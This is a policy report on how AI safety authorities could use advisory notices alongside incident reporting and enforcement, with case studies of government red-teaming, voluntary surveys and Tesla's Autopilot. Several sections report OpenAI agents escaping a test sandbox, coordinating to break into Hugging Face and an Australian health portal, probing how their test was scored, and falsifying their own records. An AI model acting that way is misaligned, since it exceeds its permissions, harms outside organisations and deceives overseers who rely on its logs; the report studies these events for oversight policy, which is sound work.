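| Case | Could the authority also compel or punish? | What the company did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's caution to OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, under privacy law | No published reply | Italy's order had already led to privacy changes |
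| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Yes, under privacy law | Suspended new downloads and changed how it handled data | Italy's block and the risk of a Korean order |
| Meta in Ireland, 2024–25 | Yes, under privacy law | Delayed training for eleven months and added safeguards | Fear of a large fine, complaints in other countries |
| US attorneys general, 2025 | Yes, through the courts | OpenAI introduced parental controls | A widely reported lawsuit |
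| Japan's request to X over Grok, 2026 | Not under the AI law | Restricted some images; no reply by the time Japan announced the request | Blocks in other countries, California's investigation |
| UK request for safety policies, 2023 | No | Six companies published answers | Publicity around the summit, policies that already existed |

We can learn much about advice without enforcement only from the last two cases, and even in the Grok case X faced legal threats elsewhere. The British government got its answers because it asked for something easy to provide when the companies wanted to make a good impression. The Japanese government wanted X to change Grok and explain its failures, but it had no summit to help it, and X hadn't replied when the minister spoke to the press.

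The companies made their biggest concessions to privacy regulators in Ireland and South Korea, which could have ordered much the same thing. An advisory body without such powers could try to gain some of this influence by also sending its notices to a regulator. A developer might then act sooner, but it might also treat the adviser's questions as the start of an enforcement case and tell the adviser less.

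## What have AI developers done with the findings of outside evaluators and investigators?

AI developers have fixed some flaws quickly after outside testers reported them. Developers seem much less willing to accept advice that would restrict what they release or when. Most of the evidence about fixes comes from the developers, who choose which ones to announce.

### How government testers report flaws

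The British and American testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, work with developers under voluntary agreements, so they test only what a developer lets them test, sometimes before a model's release. They look for weaknesses and report them privately to the developer, which decides what to fix. The institutes may then test the model again. The public may later get a summary that leaves out most of the technical details.

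OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how OpenAI fixed two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI and CAISI began working together on the product's security in July 2025. At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a way of misleading the AI model, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

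By comparison, software makers took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported. OpenAI had an easier job in one respect, because it runs ChatGPT Agent on its own servers, while many software makers have to prepare and test an update for other people's devices.

From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep testing.

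AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed some product settings, retrained some of its filters and corrected how it enforced some policies. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become much stronger. By the end, anyone looking for a way around all of them would probably have set off enough warnings to lose their account.

OpenAI didn't say how many of the reports led to a fix or how long each fix took, so the one-day repair may not be typical. The testing continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI didn't mention delaying any launch because of a finding.

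Anthropic also announced in September 2025 that the two institutes had found vulnerabilities in its systems, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Anthropic said that after one of these findings it redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking the attack the testers had used. A redesign takes more work than a patch, but Anthropic did not say how long it took, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's one day.

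Outside testers can also discover that a model has misbehaved during the test itself. On 28 July 2026, AISI detected unusual data transfers while testing OpenAI models. It stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The next day Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told OpenAI about a separate incident. OpenAI published an account of both incidents.

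### The attack on Hugging Face

The best test so far of a non-binding investigation into a frontier AI developer followed an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with little supervision, could hack. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

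Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and promised a technical report. Eight days later it added that it was working with two outside organisations: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

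OpenAI invited the investigators, and no authority was involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and read transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

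The planned visit was only two days long. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they saw much more of the evidence each time:

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | How complete the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
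| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of the relevant activity |

On 3 August, between the first two visits, the investigators asked for a broader set of data. They offered to continue without it as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would take much longer. In the next draft, the investigators warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack and that important events might be missing. OpenAI repeated the calculation, got a similar result, and invited the investigators back to study a much fuller set.

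A company has a good reason to supply more evidence when a report about to be published says "we could be missing important events", though OpenAI may just have needed those two weeks to gather the data. The fuller data also changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, and they eventually found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts.

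The investigation also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given on 21 July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to find this out, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully.

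The investigators relied on AI for most of the analysis because many of the transcripts were far too long for a person to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model made errors, tended to accept the agents' own view of events, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. Any public authority that investigates an incident of this size will face the same problem, and it would do better to use a model from a different developer.

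### What OpenAI did with the findings

METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August without a section of recommendations, so OpenAI had no specific advice to accept or refuse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, gives the company's own account of the causes and remedies. The table sets out the two accounts in the format a response register might use.

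| Subject | What METR and Redwood reported | What OpenAI said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Motive for the attack | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | Agreed that this kept many agents going, but still called the search for solutions a main cause |
| Test tasks that were impossible to solve | These drove agents to look for ways to cheat | Expanded training that rewards agents for stopping or asking for help |
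| Agents obeying other agents | Many accepted assignments from one another | Began building training that teaches agents to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Safeguards during the tests | Outside the agreed scope | Admitted that it hadn't applied its usual protections and made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models |
| Missed warnings | Outside the agreed scope | Admitted that staff saw early signs in late May and promised clearer rules for raising concerns |

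OpenAI paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release next, moved staff to safety work, and on 26 August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It said this had caused significant costs and delays. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if an automated alert flags severe misbehaviour, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The outside investigators should not get the credit for most of this. OpenAI had announced tighter controls on 21 July, before they arrived, and said the later changes responded to the incident and to the abilities of its next model, Astra. The security company CrowdStrike was also advising OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the METR and Redwood assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigators probably did more to improve the explanation of the attack than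 to decide what OpenAI changed.

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent communicating with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the May incident was. They had the affected system repaired and the tests resumed, and within days the agents had found new ways out. OpenAI said it was still reviewing why its processes had failed. That is one of the most important questions, and an accident investigator would probably have made it central, because the answer could help other developers.

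Critics also wanted more detail. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the technical report included almost none of the models' reasoning and nothing about what OpenAI's employees had been thinking. The company's shorter blog post did quote the models. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

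### Who controlled the inquiry?

The main objection to this investigation is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, set its limits. OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, but by its own account, agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May and went on breaking into OpenAI's systems until 19 July. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate.

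OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred. OpenAI reviewed several drafts of the report, but METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication. The ATSB also sends drafts to the companies it investigates, but they can only comment.

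A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter called for the kind of access the NTSB gets, and for legislation to compel companies that refuse.

METR had asked for more access than it got. On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a post about how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the post said they would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and eventually most of the transcripts. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had also made off-limits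 to its own researchers, and training was outside the investigation's scope.

METR defended the arrangement. It thought bringing in outsiders early was very valuable, and it praised OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and answering questions. It also stood by its main conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. That statement is a useful safeguard, because readers can see where information is missing and that the investigators would have objected to a serious unexplained cut.

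However, METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. Unlike an investigator with legal powers, METR needs developers to invite it back, so it has a reason to be polite even if everything it writes is true.

The limits on scope seem more damaging than the redactions. The investigation produced a detailed and apparently honest account of what the agents did, but the public must still rely mostly on OpenAI to know whether the problem has been fixed. A public authority could use a similar voluntary arrangement but insist on choosing its own questions, and publish any that the company refused to answer.

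### A survey that companies are free to ignore

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades the safety practices of leading AI companies about twice a year. It also sends them a survey and publishes the answers, so its index is a small test of whether companies will reply voluntarily. The table compares the July 2025 edition with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026.

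| Company | Answered in July 2025? | Answered in July 2026? | Score in July 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | No | 0.33 |

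In 2026 the five companies that answered the survey had the five highest scores. This fits the unravelling argument, which holds that companies with good news should reply and the rest should stay silent. But answering can itself raise a company's score, because the institute counts participation as one of its 37 indicators and the answers give reviewers more evidence in the company's favour. Z.ai, the lowest-scoring company that replied, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't reply, so answering the survey could alone have decided their order.

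The 2025 results contradict the theory that a developer's silence is a bad sign. Anthropic received the highest grade that July without answering, while xAI and Zhipu AI answered and received poor grades.

The answers from 2025 also show how the wording of a question affects the reply. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their safety research teams and give the number of technical staff. xAI reported two teams totaling four people. Zhipu AI said the information was confidential. OpenAI wrote that it had "multiple teams" but gave no numbers. A year later xAI didn't return the survey, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI may have learned from its frank answer to stay silent, although the company has changed in many other ways since then.

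Multiple-choice questions got clearer answers. OpenAI and xAI both selected "No policy" when asked whether a written policy required them to tell an outside authority if a model exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk. Zhipu AI said it had to notify a regulator. OpenAI and xAI also said they hadn't tested their latest models by training them further on dangerous tasks. OpenAI's reason was that outsiders couldn't retrain its models this way because it kept control of them, so it tested versions without the usual refusals instead. Safety notices could use the same format, with a few fixed options followed by space for an explanation that experts can assess.

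A published answer can still be unreliable. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said its plans for responding to incidents included thresholds for escalating concerns and staff on call. After the Hugging Face attack, it admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. The 2025 answer may have described the plans accurately, but nobody outside the company could tell how well they worked until they failed.

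OpenAI's position on notifying authorities seems to have changed little between the two editions. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers were still recommending that it commit to telling authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. They also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of its models before using them widely in-house. The monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory in August partly meets that second recommendation. The attack is much more likely than the index to have prompted the change, since OpenAI cited the attack when it announced it.

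Other recommendations would limit what managers can decide. The reviewers asked OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers, and asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their weakened commitments to pause development. Three months is too short to judge whether companies will accept such advice. But according to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did.

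### Copying good practice and keeping promises

Developers often fail to adopt safety practices even when a competitor has shown that they are possible. In December 2025, researchers led by Lily Stelling at the non-profit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, but a framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

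The same result suggests a kind of notice that would be useful and take little effort. An authority could tell a developer that a named competitor already does something better and ask whether it will do the same. However, the study measured what companies had written, so a company could raise its score by improving the document without changing its practices.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about eight commitments they made to the US government, starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

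A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the researchers could count only public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But the government had collected the promises without requiring companies to report on them in a standard way, so two years later outsiders had to search for whatever each company had chosen to publish.

### Which findings lead to changes?

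Developers act fastest when a finding is specific and they can fix it without changing the model. CAISI could demonstrate that its attack worked, and OpenAI could fix the flaws on its own servers. AISI's findings on biological misuse required new training for some filters and several rounds of testing, but OpenAI could do this work alongside its launches. Both institutes also reported privately, so OpenAI could fix the problems before it had to discuss them publicly.

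Cost doesn't explain everything. OpenAI already had monitoring systems and other protections, but it left them off in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, partly to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Extending the monitoring to these tests would surely have cost less than the investigation, repairs and delayed training. If an outside adviser had known about the gap and pointed it out, OpenAI might well have agreed to close it. But outsiders had little chance of noticing, because the tests took place inside the company on a model it never meant to release.

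Developers have a much weaker record of following advice that conflicts with a release date. Neither institute's published work with OpenAI in 2025 includes a postponed launch, and several developers have weakened their promises to pause. OpenAI accepted a costly delay in August 2026, but only after its agents had attacked another company and the whole industry was watching. A recommendation to stop training in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents communicating without permission, would have rested on much weaker evidence and cost nearly as much to follow.

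## How do advisory notices compare with mandatory incident reporting?

In late May 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission, an outside authority had little chance of finding out. Without knowing, it couldn't have advised OpenAI to stop the tests or warned other developers to check their own agents.

Mandatory incident reporting requires companies to inform an authority about incidents, while a safety advisory notice lets the authority inform companies and the public. Without mandatory reports, the authority has to rely on voluntary testing or on tips from journalists and former employees, and it can't count on either.

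### Which incidents must AI developers report?

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires reports from developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports. Members of the US Congress have also proposed a national reporting duty.

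| Law or bill | Incidents it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
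| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
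| AI Incident Reporting Act (US bill) | A model trying to evade human oversight or safeguards; unauthorised access to model weights; chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats | 7 days after discovery | The US Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Unauthorised access to model weights; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls; loss of control | 72 hours | The US Commerce Department |

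The definitions of a reportable incident matter at least as much as the deadlines. Most of California's incident categories require a death, an injury or some other serious harm. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the behaviour shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

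The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report loss of control even if nobody was harmed. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their June discussion draft gave developers 15 days to report, but the bill gives them 72 hours. It would also override state reporting rules, including those in California and New York.

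The AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. Its sponsor, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The bill would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Moran thought a bill limited to reporting might win bipartisan support more easily than a broad AI law.

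California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can impose much larger fines.

The public will learn little from individual incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The summaries start in 2027, so there is no official count yet of the reports California has received. The EU's AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives either.

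### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The agent also got into three other government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by The Guardian and Reuters. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent didn't appear to have obtained anyone's personal details and called the incident minor in terms of privacy.

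OpenAI found out about the access in August and told the Australian government in September, almost three months after the access occurred, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The table compares what a reporting duty and a system of notices might have achieved at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a reporting duty would have done | What a notice could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
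| Late May | OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission | Alerted an authority, but only if the duty covered near misses | Nothing without a report |
| 18 June | The agent entered the portal | Nothing, because OpenAI hadn't noticed | Nothing about this incident, though an earlier general warning might have helped |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Nothing about the portal | Asked every developer to search its records for similar intrusions |
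| August | OpenAI learned of the portal access | Started the clock | Nothing, because the authority still didn't know |
| September | OpenAI told the government | Probably produced a report sooner, through a proper channel | Warned other agencies, governments and developers |

OpenAI learned of the access in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened. Better monitoring would have shortened that delay, but a reporting deadline would not have, because OpenAI could not report something it had not noticed.

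The time saved after that depends on when in August OpenAI found out. With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard by 3 September at the latest, and possibly in the first week of August. Under California's 15-day limit, a company that discovered the access on 31 August could have waited until 15 September, so OpenAI's email might have been on time.

California's reporting duty probably wouldn't have applied, because the agent took general health statistics and hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control category fits the incident better, but that report would have gone to the US government. To hear about the incident reliably, Australia needed its own reporting duty or an agreement with other governments to pass on reports about Australian systems.

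METR and Redwood were also unlikely to discover that the agent had entered the portal, because the period they could study began eight days later.

The best opportunity for a notice came in July, after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face. An authority in any country could then have advised developers to check whether their agents had entered other organisations' systems in recent months. OpenAI already had a strong reason to check, so the notice might not have made it check sooner. The notice could have been more useful to developers who thought the attack concerned only OpenAI.

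A notice can also go to the possible victims. Before the June access, the Australian Government had warned its agencies in a policy advisory that frontier AI made known vulnerabilities, outdated systems and poor security habits more dangerous, and had told them to apply basic security measures consistently. The agent still got in, although the advisory might have prevented other intrusions. General advice like this doesn't depend on incident reports, but an agency can't learn from it which of its websites an agent has just entered.

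### Australia's response

The government responded to an AI incident with a review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), rather than an advisory notice. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that misbehaved during an internet research task. The review covered which incidents companies should report, where they should send the reports, and how they should cooperate with the government during an incident. A notice could have explained how the model gained access and asked other developers to look for similar behaviour.

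OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted that it should have responded better. In early October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on AI. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), he said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework in Australia. He also said that new monitoring let staff stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to. That monitoring could do more than a reporting rule to shorten the delay before OpenAI learns of an incident, which in this case lasted weeks.

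On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for incidents that include misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Such reporting would cover the portal access much more clearly than California's law does. But accepting the recommendation created no new duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Albanese also announced planned standards that would require rapid notification, along with a regulator to enforce them. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

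The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings. Developers elsewhere can therefore read what Australia might require, but not the review's account of what went wrong. A good advisory notice would contain that account, and the government could publish such a notice before parliament passes any law.

### The British case for a reporting duty

Britain has one of the world's most capable testing bodies, but no law requires frontier developers to report incidents to it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons on 18 November, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the country's AI safeguards.

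The committee praises AISI's work but points out that it depends on voluntary cooperation. A developer might not give AISI a model before release, might not report an incident, or might do nothing if AISI judged the model less safe than the developer did. An advisory notice could help only with the last problem, by making the disagreement public.

The committee's inquiry began on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, followed by representatives of four large developers, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees described commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial incentives that can discourage staff from speaking up. If staff are afraid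 to contact an authority, it is less likely to learn about problems informally, and a duty on the company to report them becomes more important.

The developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. They might also disagree about what counts as an incident worth mentioning. A legal definition of an incident would at least give them all the same test.

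The committee wants near misses reported as well as incidents that cause harm. It proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. An agreement could help with cases like the Medicare portal, where the developer and the affected system are in different countries, if it settled which governments should receive the report.

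### What can go wrong with mandatory reports?

A reporting duty usually starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. This gives companies a reason to monitor less, because better monitoring costs money and produces more reports, each of which may bring awkward questions. The drug company in Dranove and Jin's review had a similar reason to run fewer studies of side effects.

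Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which heard from Kwon, tried to deal with this. Its final report recommends active risk monitoring and clear reporting deadlines, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants independent evaluators inside AI developers, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. In an earlier letter to Albanese, it said these evaluators should report incidents and safety findings. They might notice problems the company had missed or preferred not to mention.

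A company may also decide that an incident falls outside the definition. The attack on Hugging Face would be a difficult case under California law. It injured nobody, but some of the agents falsified their records, which could count as deceiving the developer. OpenAI's lawyers would then have to decide whether the deception showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about that, so a company that preferred not to report the incident could argue that it didn't have to.

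A broad definition causes different problems. If every escape from a test environment counts, a developer running thousands of agents might send so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. The developer would also have a strong reason to reduce the number of escapes, and could do so by training models not to try. But careless training might instead produce models that try only when they think nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases, so the authority would need other evidence to tell them apart.

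Short deadlines give earlier warning but make reports less accurate. A report sent within 72 hours of the attack on Hugging Face would probably have contained OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR later corrected that explanation. If an authority had immediately repeated it in a notice, other developers might have focused on protecting their answer keys and too little on how their agents responded to unclear scoring.

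The EU's code of practice partly solves this by calling for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An authority could publish a short notice after the first report, label the cause as preliminary, and correct it later.

A company can also meet the deadline with a report that contains very little. The FRONTIER Act would require only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It would leave other details to later regulations and give officials no power to demand documents or interview staff about the report. A company worried about lawsuits might report only the minimum.

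### Limited-use protection

The Australian committee would address defensive reporting with limited-use protection for what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company based on what they found.

A developer gets some protection for reporting an incident frankly, but no immunity for what its agents do. For example, if a developer reported that one of its agents had copied files from a hospital, the regulator could not use the report to fine the developer. It could still use the hospital's own records to do so, if they showed that the developer had broken the law.

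Australia already gives similar protection to companies that share information about cyber incidents with the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency. The government's rapid review recommended exploring comparable protections for reports about AI, including near misses. Protection seems most valuable for near misses, because people outside the company are otherwise unlikely to find out about them.

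A legal duty can force a company to send a report but can't easily make the report informative. This is the best argument for giving companies something in return for compulsory reports, though the public may wonder why they should get anything for obeying the law. A rule that restrains only regulators would also leave customers free to sue, so a developer's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible.

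Limited-use protection could also conflict with publication. If an authority named the developer in a notice based on a protected report, regulators and claimants would know where to look. Regulators could then more easily build a case from other evidence, and developers might be less frank in their next reports. So an authority should normally leave the developer's name out of a notice based on a protected report, unless the developer agrees or the incident is already public.

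### Turning reports into warnings

A confidential incident report informs the authority that receives it, but not other developers whose agents have the same fault. California's annual summary may arrive many months after an incident, by which time developers could have released several new models. Advisory notices could warn other developers sooner.

American aviation has combined confidential reports with non-binding warnings since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can tell NASA about near misses through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. When a report shows a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that could fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA, but can't order it to act.

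This scheme is voluntary, but an authority could handle mandatory reports in the same way. After the Medicare incident, for example, it might have published a notice with four parts:

- an agent doing research online had entered parts of a government website without authorisation
- the developer had not noticed for at least six weeks
- other developers should search their records for similar access and check whether their monitoring would detect it
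- anyone who found a case should tell the owner of the affected system through a named contact.

The authority could have published this within days of OpenAI's email without naming OpenAI or giving enough technical detail to help an attacker. It could have followed with a longer account once it understood the cause.

Anonymity is harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. NASA receives reports from a very large number of people, while an AI notice could concern only a few developers, so readers could guess which one. The authority could make guessing harder by waiting until several developers had reported similar problems, but that would delay the warning. For a serious hazard, it should probably publish quickly and accept that some readers will guess correctly.

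Advisory notices could also collect incident reports. An authority that had heard about one agent entering a website could ask every developer whether it had seen anything similar, including cases too minor to meet the legal definition of an incident. Developers could refuse to answer, but any replies might show whether the problem was one company's mistake or common across the industry. Legislators could also use the replies to decide whether the definition was too narrow.

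OpenAI introduced a third arrangement in September 2026, a voluntary scheme for disclosing incidents. Under such a scheme, a company can disclose problems that no law covers, without waiting for an authority to publish a notice. But the company also chooses which incidents to disclose and when, and it can change its policy if the disclosures embarrass it. An authority could still warn other developers about a fault disclosed this way, as it would after a mandatory report, but it couldn't assume that no incidents had occurred just because none were disclosed.

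## How do advisory notices compare with enforcement?

Enforcement can make a company act after advice has failed, but it needs more evidence, can take years and doesn't always settle the dispute. For example, the NTSB advised Tesla to change its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later pressed the company into a recall.

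### Tesla and Autopilot

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?*, the NTSB recommended on 28 September 2017 that Tesla limit Autopilot to highways and check more effectively that drivers were paying attention. It gave other carmakers similar advice, and InsideEVs reported that only Tesla didn't respond.

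The NTSB repeated the advice in February 2020 after investigating another crash. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk on 25 October 2021 that Tesla still hadn't answered. In the meantime, according to BloombergQuint, Tesla had adjusted the sensors that detect a driver's hands on the steering wheel, and in 2021 it began using cameras inside the car to monitor drivers. The NTSB had mentioned such cameras in 2017 as a potentially good measure.

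Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads other than highways without junctions. George McGee crashed in Key Largo about a year and a half after the NTSB first wrote to the company. If Tesla had limited Autopilot to those highways, the system couldn't have been steering his car at the intersection where he crashed.

NHTSA opened its own investigation on 13 August 2021. About six weeks later, Tesla sent its cars a software update that helped Autopilot recognise parked emergency vehicles. *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* (Morris, 2021) reported that NHTSA thought Tesla should have treated the update as a recall, even though the company could fix the cars over the internet.

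The agency widened the investigation in June 2022 and examined roughly 1,000 crashes. Its staff began meeting with Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla filed a recall of about two million vehicles eight weeks later, on 12 December. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings.

The recall was another software update, and it didn't limit Autopilot to highways. According to Teslarati, it made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from highways, and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

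In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the fix had worked. By then it knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* added that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it.

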